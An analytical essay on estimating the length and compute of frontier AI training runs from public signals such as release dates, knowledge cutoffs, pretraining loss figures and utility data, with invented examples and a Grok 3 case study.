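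An evaluator could still publish a useful statement without revealing much, such as that a named model's weights were not updated between two dates. To make the statement checkable, the developer could record hashes of the weights when the pause began and ended. If the hashes matched, that copy of the weights hadn't changed. Training could have continued on another copy, though, so the evaluator would still need the scheduler's records. Hashing the weights twice would take far less computation than Gensyn's method, which hashed them at every step.

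### One base model, several releases

Because developers can resume from any checkpoint, several products may come from one pretraining run, which makes it easy to count the same compute twice. The invented model's first release took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and the improved version took 1.5 × 10²⁶. The second figure includes the first, so the developer used only 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for both, not the 2.6 × 10²⁶ that adding them would give.

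Developers seldom say which releases share a base, and outsiders try to work it out from features they can observe.

| Feature | When two releases match | When they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The models may be the same size | Weak evidence of separate bases, because developers also set prices to compete |
| Speed | The models may have similar numbers of active parameters | The difference may come from the chips or software that serve the model |
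| Knowledge cutoff | They may share a base, or only a collection of data | The developer pretrained again, or added newer data to an old base |
| Tokenizer | Little evidence either way | Strong evidence of separate pretraining |

A model's price and speed give some information about how many active parameters it has, because more active parameters mean more arithmetic per token. But they can mislead. GPT-5.5's modest price was one reason an outside analyst doubted that it was Spud, the new base model.

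The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is harder to change. A model has a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary, so a developer that adopts a new vocabulary normally has to pretrain again. Customers can detect a change by comparing two models' token counts for the same text. According to thezvi, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o another, so GPT-4o was almost certainly not GPT-4 with more post-training. A shared tokenizer is much weaker evidence that two models came from the same pretraining run, because companies reuse tokenizers for years, and Microsoft's MAI-2 uses the same one as OpenAI's models.

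Another test is to ask models about events from each month before their cutoffs. If two models' accuracy drops in the same months, they probably learned from the same data. But a model may fail to produce a fact it has learned, so a drop may result from its post-training.

Dates on charts are a poorer guide. In METR's chart of Anthropic's models, two internal models share dates with public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) infers that each pair is two checkpoints of one pretrained model. This is plausible but not much more than a guess, since two separate models could have the same date. The scores within the pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay equates to about three weeks of progress on METR's trend. But the training need not have taken three weeks. The trend describes how fast the company's best models improve, and a short RL run on many chips could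 produce the same gain in days.

### Separating generations by prediction error

OpenAI's November 2026 figures for the pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity) of 13 models give outsiders a more direct way to tell base models apart. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the results. A lower loss means better prediction.

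OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. This means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, gave it 47%.

OpenAI measures the loss of the base model, before fine-tuning and RL, so two releases built on the same base should have the same loss even if they behave very differently. If the losses differ, the developer must have pretrained the base further, unless the measurement changed.

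Equal figures are weaker evidence that two models share a base. thezvi notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score similarly, but Brockman had described GPT-5.5 as a new pretrained model. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Microsoft compared with the base of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so two companies had reached the same loss with different models.

The sequence of loss figures suggests where one generation of base models replaced another. Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and it began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, the loss fell by less than 0.006 in three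 months, which even a small measurement error could hide. At the new rate it falls by about 0.04, so outsiders can separate recent generations more easily.

The improvement at GPT-5.3 may mean that OpenAI pretrained a new base before Spud, or that it continued training the older base on newer data. These histories imply very different run lengths, and a table of losses isn't enough to tell which one happened. The chart's horizontal axis shows when OpenAI released or evaluated each model, so a change in the trend in February 2026 probably reflects training done some months earlier.

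gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, combines the figures with public remarks to estimate the length of the runs. The post places Spud at about March 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra five to six months later, and cites outside estimates of three to four months for a developer's largest runs. It proposes that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research and then scaled up in a few steps that may have overlapped.

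The arithmetic supports the overlap if those dates are roughly right. One run of three to four months fits into the window, with one to three months left for post-training. Two such runs, one after the other, would take six to eight months. So if OpenAI pretrained more than one new base in that time, the runs overlapped or at least one was shorter than usual. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

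### Objections to the loss figures

OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, which it chose because it relies on that dataset most when judging its own pretraining. A developer can improve its score on code by putting more code into the training data, without a longer run or a bigger model. OpenAI acknowledges that other developers use different test data and training mixes.

A change of tokenizer can also distort the comparison, because the loss is an average per token. If a new tokenizer puts 10% more text into each token, each token is harder to predict. A model that would have scored 0.91 with the old tokenizer could then score about 1.00, an increase as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If it didn't, and the new tokens are longer, the tokenizer change explains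 some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that companies may need to report the loss per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

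The most serious problem in estimating run length is that extra training time changes the loss very little. Donaghy and colleagues found that Open-1B's held-out loss fell in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, training on twice as many tokens reduces the loss by only about 3%, and reducing it from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as many tokens. The exponent comes from a tiny model trained on different data, so it doesn't transfer to OpenAI's models, but it shows why a better loss is much more likely to come from a larger model, better data or better methods than from a longer run. OpenAI attributes the 2026 drop in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without those figures, outsiders can tell that a new base model is better but not how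 long it took to train.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Even a complete record of pretraining would miss post-training, which makes up a growing share of total compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 had a smaller base model and more post-training than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and very likely used less compute in total. An analyst who assumed that each new version used more compute than the last would have got the order wrong.

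The loss figures published a year later fit the pretraining part of this account. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the OpenAI models released around the same time, as a larger base model should. The figures can't confirm the rest of the account, because RL happens after the base model is finished. OpenAI points out that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do but doesn't reduce its log-perplexity.

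The total depends on the ratio r of post-training to pretraining compute:

total = pretraining × (1 + r)

Suppose a large model uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 10 for post-training, and its successor uses 30 units for each. The successor's total is 60 units, or 55% of the larger model's, but its pretraining compute is only 30% of the larger model's. To match the larger model's total, the successor would need 80 units of post-training, an r of about 2.7. These numbers are invented, but they show that the ranking of two models by compute can depend on a ratio that developers rarely publish.

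The ratio also affects run length. If both phases in this example used the same chips at the same utilisation, the successor would spend as many days on post-training as on pretraining, so even exact pretraining dates would cover only half of its active time.

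## Combining the signals into bounds on run length

To turn these signals into a length, an analyst needs four dates. Call the earliest and latest days on which the run could have started a and b, and the earliest and latest days on which it could have ended c and d. The longest possible run starts on a and ends on d, and the shortest starts on b and ends on c, so

c − b ≤ length ≤ d − a

If b falls after c, c − b is negative, so the minimum is zero. For example, if a developer first mentions a run in June and the model's knowledge cutoff is in May, the dates don't rule out a one-day run. For many closed models, including GPT-5.5, outsiders have no firm latest start, so the dates give only a maximum.

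If a run started between dates a and b and ended between dates c and d, its longest and shortest possible lengths differ by (b − a) + (d − c), the uncertainty about the start plus the uncertainty about the end. Even if the end date is known exactly, the range is as wide as the uncertainty about the start.

All four dates have to be based on the same definition of the run. If a and b describe the start of pretraining and d is a release date, the result also covers post-training, so it shouldn't be compared with another model's pretraining time.

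When several signals bear on the same date, the analyst takes the latest of the candidates for a and for c, and the earliest of the candidates for b and for d. This keeps the interval as narrow as the evidence allows, but it also means that one false report can set a bound. For example, a premature report that a model "has begun training" would set b even if every later statement were accurate. It is safer to move each date outward by its likely error before comparing them. If a then falls after b, or c after d, at least one of the signals is wrong or refers to a different run.

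An interval that depends on four dates is less reliable than the individual dates. If each date has a 90% chance of being a true bound, all four hold 66% of the time when their errors are independent and 60% of the time when the errors never coincide. To be 90% sure that all four hold, however the errors are related, an analyst needs each date to be about 97.5% reliable.

### Signals for each date

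| Signal | Date it supplies | Typical slack | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hall opens | a | Weeks to months in dating the opening, and often a month or more before the run starts | The run began on older chips or at another site |
| "Has begun training" | b | Days to about two months | The speaker means a small test or another model |
| "Is training now" | b and c | Possibly months from either end | Runs overlap, so the remark may fit several |
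| "Has finished pretraining" | d | Days to weeks | Reporters treat the day of the remark as the last day of the run |
| Knowledge cutoff | c | Three to six months before release for recent models | The developer added newer data after pretraining |
| Release, or first use by testers | d | One to seven months after pretraining for the OpenAI models with reported dates | RL may continue for later versions |
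| Utility's interval data | All four | One interval, usually 15 minutes to an hour | The chips pass to another job and the load stays level |
| Fast meter in the right place | All four | Five to ten minutes | Testing looks like training, and the meter doesn't identify the model |

A training run can start long after its data hall opens, even when everything goes to plan, because chips still have to arrive and pass their tests after the building is ready. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, SemiAnalysis expected the site's capacity to be in place by the third quarter of 2025, but expected it to be fully training large models only in early 2026.

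Hiring and the lengths of documented runs are missing from the table because neither supplies any of the four dates.

### An invented case

Suppose a hall became operational on 1 January and the developer confirmed on 1 March that it was training a model there. The model has a knowledge cutoff of 31 May, and customers began using it in mid-July, so the analyst puts the latest plausible end of training at 15 July. The shortest possible run, from 1 March to 31 May, is 91 days. The longest, from 1 January to 15 July, is 195 days.

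At a constant 100 megawatts, the site uses 2.4 gigawatt-hours a day, so the run used between 218 and 468 gigawatt-hours. At the 290 billion FLOP per joule from the first section, the compute lies between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both figures are above the thresholds in California and the European Union, so a regulator would not need tighter bounds to decide whether the law applied.

An analyst who needs a single figure should use the geometric mean of the 91-day and 195-day bounds, 133 days, which is at most 1.46 times too long or too short. The ordinary midpoint, 143 days, could be 1.57 times too long.

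The extremes are less likely than the middle, because a 91-day run needs both the latest start and the earliest end. If every day within each of the start and end windows is equally likely, there is an 80% chance that the run lasted between 114 and 172 days, a range whose upper figure is only 1.5 times the lower one. The days may not be equally likely, though, because a developer paying for a finished hall has good reason to start early, while testing tends to delay the start.

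The start window is 59 days wide and the end window is 45 days wide, so learning the exact start date would leave 45 days of uncertainty in the run length, and learning the exact end date would leave 59.

### Subtracting a pause

Suppose the developer discloses that it paused this training run for 14 days in April. The pause falls between 1 March and 31 May, so every possible run contains it, and the active time is between 77 and 181 days. The interval is still 104 days wide, but the ratio of the upper bound to the lower rises from 2.14 to 2.35, because removing 14 days takes 15% off the shortest run and only 7% off the longest. If the chips drew no power during the pause, the energy falls to between 185 and 434 gigawatt-hours.

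The effect of a stoppage depends on when it happened and how sure the analyst is of it.

| Stoppage | Active days | Longest ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 to 195 | 2.14 |
| 14 days in April, disclosed by the developer | 77 to 181 | 2.35 |
| 14-day shutdown of the whole site in mid-February | 91 to 181 | 1.99 |
| 14 days in April, rumoured but unconfirmed | 77 to 195 | 2.53 |

The February shutdown narrows the interval by taking two weeks off the longest possible run. The shortest run begins on 1 March, after the shutdown, so it isn't affected. No one had confirmed that the run was under way before the shutdown, and a site shutdown doesn't show that it had started, so 1 March remains the latest possible start, b. If the developer had instead said that it paused this particular run in mid-February, the first day of the pause would replace 1 March as b.

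A rumoured pause widens the interval most, because the analyst has to subtract it from the lower bound on run length in case it happened, but leave the upper bound unchanged in case it didn't.

### Adding the documented runs

An analyst can use the record of past runs to estimate which lengths inside the interval are more likely. One way is to give each length a weight. For example, the weights could follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 90 days, with nine runs in ten between about 40 and 205 days, which is roughly the spread of the documented runs. The analyst then multiplies each length's weight by the number of combinations of start and end dates that give that length.

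In the invented case without a pause, this moves the middle estimate from 143 days to 134, and the 80% range from 114–172 days to 108–163. Centring the curve on 230 days, the length that Epoch's trend gives for a late-2026 model, would put the middle estimate at 146. The two centres are 140 days apart, but the estimates differ by only 12 because the four dates rule out most of the lengths where the curves differ.

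Even that small correction is probably in the wrong direction here. The documented lengths mostly cover pretraining, whereas a release date and a knowledge cutoff bound the end of all training before release. An analyst who applies pretraining lengths to this longer period will underestimate it.

Past runs mislead more when the dates are loose, because the estimate then depends mostly on those runs. An analyst who had only the 90-day figure for Trinity Large would have overestimated its 33-day run by a factor of 2.7. Using the longest documented run as a hard limit is also wrong. Cutting the invented case off at 180 days would remove 15 days that the dates allow, only because no developer had yet reported a longer run for a large language model. Giving those days a low weight expresses the same doubt without excluding them.

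### Grok 3

Grok 3, which xAI launched in February 2025, is a good test of the method. Elon Musk and xAI described several of the stages publicly, and Epoch AI has published a run length of 90 days and a total of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

On 22 July 2024 Musk wrote that training had started at about 4:20 that morning on 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster* (2024) quotes the post and reports it as the start of training. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* (2024) says training probably hadn't begun, since finding faults and tuning the cluster would take time, and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that only about 32,000 chips were in place. It adds that Musk may have made up the hour, since he has long joked about the number 420.

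Six weeks later, Musk announced the same cluster again. He wrote on 2 September that the team had brought the 100,000-chip cluster, named Colossus, online over the weekend, which began on 31 August (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). The two announcements make sense if part of the cluster was running in July and all of it by September.

The cautious choice for the earliest start is 22 July, since a run could have begun on the first 32,000 chips and grown. It could also have begun on rented chips elsewhere, as Data Center Dynamics reported that xAI was thought to be renting about 16,000 H100s from Oracle. But xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) describes the model as trained on Colossus, which makes a long early phase on rented chips unlikely.

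The end date is much clearer. Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, quotes Musk's post that "Pretraining is now complete". Junge, who watched the launch presentation, wrote in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights* that pretraining ended early in January 2025. If "early" means the first ten days, c is 1 January and d is 10 January.

There is no good date for b, the start of pretraining. Read literally, Musk's July post puts it on 22 July, but the training he announced may have been for a different model from the one the company later released. Hetzner's article of 3 September reported only a plan, that the cluster "will train" the third Grok model. The only other limit on the start is that it came before the end, so the dates alone allow anything from zero to 172 days of pretraining.

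The table gives the run length for each of three possible start dates, and the compute the run would have used at about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, the rate implied by Epoch's figures.

| Start of pretraining | Length (days) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July, when Musk first announced training | 163 to 172 | 6.3 to 6.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 31 August, when the full cluster came online | 123 to 132 | 4.8 to 5.1 × 10²⁶ |
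| 3 to 12 October, counting back 90 days from the end | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

The top row's compute is too high because only about a third of the chips would have been in use for the first 40 days. Correcting for this gives a total of 5.3 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run that began in July would be nearly twice as long as Epoch's figure but would have used only 50 to 60% more compute.

Epoch's 90-day figure fits inside the interval and implies that pretraining began 33 to 42 days after the full cluster came online. That delay is believable, since the Marin team spent a month testing a cluster less than a hundredth of the size before its launch. But a mid-September start is just as consistent with the dates and would add about three weeks to the run.

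Grok 3 launched on 17 February. Using that date as the end of pretraining would give a maximum of 210 days, at least 38 too many. The launch wasn't the end of all training either. Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) reported xAI's statement that the reasoning version was still in training. In its own post, dated 19 February, xAI expected frequent updates over the next few months, and *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* (Buntz, 2025) quotes Musk's expectation that the model would improve "literally every day". So if the run includes post-training, these sources put its end no earlier than 19 February but don't give a latest date.

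### Length from compute and compute from length

Epoch's compute total does not settle the run length, although it appears to provide a second method of estimating it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 102 days, which is within 14% of the 90 days.

It isn't a second method. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Grok 3 on training time, available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. The length went into the total, and dividing the total by a daily rate only gets the length back:

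length recovered = length assumed × (daily rate assumed ÷ daily rate used to divide)

If the two rates are equal, the analyst gets back the 90 days they started with. Here the answer is 102 days because Epoch's numbers imply utilisation of about 45% and the division used 40%, so the 12-day difference is not evidence of when xAI trained the model. The reasoning can also be circular in the other direction, when an analyst assumes a compute total because a model seems to belong to a certain class, derives a run length from it, and then multiplies that length by the cluster's speed to get the same total.

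Epoch has published two compute totals. The page with the 90-day figure gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives 4.6 × 10²⁶. At the same daily rate, the higher total would take 118 days, and pretraining would have begun between 5 and 14 September, within two weeks of the full cluster coming online. Epoch may have changed some other input, so the higher total is not evidence of a longer run. But someone could cite Epoch's data for either start date.

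Reported chip-hours can be circular in the same way. Buntz reports that Grok 3 used around 200 million GPU-hours and credits the number to Wikipedia. On 100,000 chips that is 83 days, close to Epoch's figure. The number is valuable evidence if xAI took it from its records, but it adds nothing if somebody multiplied 100,000 chips by a guess of about 83 days. Buntz also gives roughly 31 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. On Meta's 16,384 chips that is 79 days, ten fewer than the 89 in Epoch's list, and downtime could account for the gap. This mismatch is more reassuring than a perfect match, because a chip-hour figure calculated from the 89 days would have given 89 back.

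The problem spreads when estimates for one model feed into estimates for the next. According to its method notes, Epoch AI may estimate chip-time partly by "comparison to typical training runs" when a developer doesn't report it. For its 2025 projections in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, Epoch started the length of the largest run at 100 days, based on "recent data points like Grok-3 and GPT-4". An analyst who finds that a 2026 model was "typically" trained for 100 days may be relying on the same two estimates.

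Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours. It based this on what it knows of Grok 3's resources and an assumption about how far xAI scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant. If Grok 3's pretraining lasted 123 days and the Grok 4 estimate grew in proportion, the 310 gigawatt-hours would become about 420. Dividing 246 million hours by the 200,000 chips that Colossus had by then gives 51 days, but this figure also follows from the assumptions and is not a measurement of Grok 4's run.

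The record of documented runs has the same weakness when it is applied to Grok 3. With the weights from the invented case, the middle estimate for Grok 3 is 84 days and the 80% range is 46 to 138. This is only weak support for Epoch's estimate of 90 days, because the weights were already centred on 90 and the dates did little except remove the longest runs. Grok 3 is also one of the 14 runs behind the weights. Removing it alone barely changes their median of about 90 days, but removing all four closed models whose run lengths probably depend on inference (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large and Grok 3) lowers the median to about 70.

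To estimate length from compute without this circularity, an analyst needs a compute total that wasn't derived from the run's length. Where the developer publishes the number of tokens and active parameters, the analyst can calculate the total from those. For some closed models, Epoch estimates compute by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is better known. In Epoch's test on held-out models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put a 90-day run anywhere from 41 to 198 days, which is no narrower than the range of 30 to 180 days from documented runs. Epoch also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, since their scores may depend on compute differently.

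### The most useful extra fact

The end of Grok 3's pretraining is already known to within about nine days, but the start is hardly known. The table shows how different discoveries would change the interval, using invented dates in the last three rows.

| Extra fact | Shortest (days) | Longest (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 172 |
| The run needed the full cluster from its first day | 0 | 132 |
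| Pretraining ended on exactly 5 January | 0 | 167 |
| Pretraining was under way on 15 October | 78 | 172 |
| The first weight update was on 3 October | 90 | 99 |

The date of the first weight update would help by far the most. It would cut the interval from 172 days to nine and reduce the date-related error in the compute estimate to 10% or less. A dated remark from October that pretraining was under way would be easier to find and would still help considerably, raising the minimum from zero to 78 days. The exact end date would lower the maximum by only five days. Grok 3's knowledge cutoff would add almost nothing, because it is evidence about the end date.

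An analyst would ordinarily look for a start date in the local utility's records, but those may omit much of Colossus's load because its first stages ran off the grid. In July 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics, xAI had only 8 megawatts from the grid and was probably using gas generators, while Hetzner reported that city utility officials expected the site to need as much as 150 megawatts. Records of the generators' output or fuel use would have shown the load rising, but a month of heavy testing would also have raised it. To tell testing from training, the analyst would need evidence tied to the model, such as the date of its first saved checkpoint.
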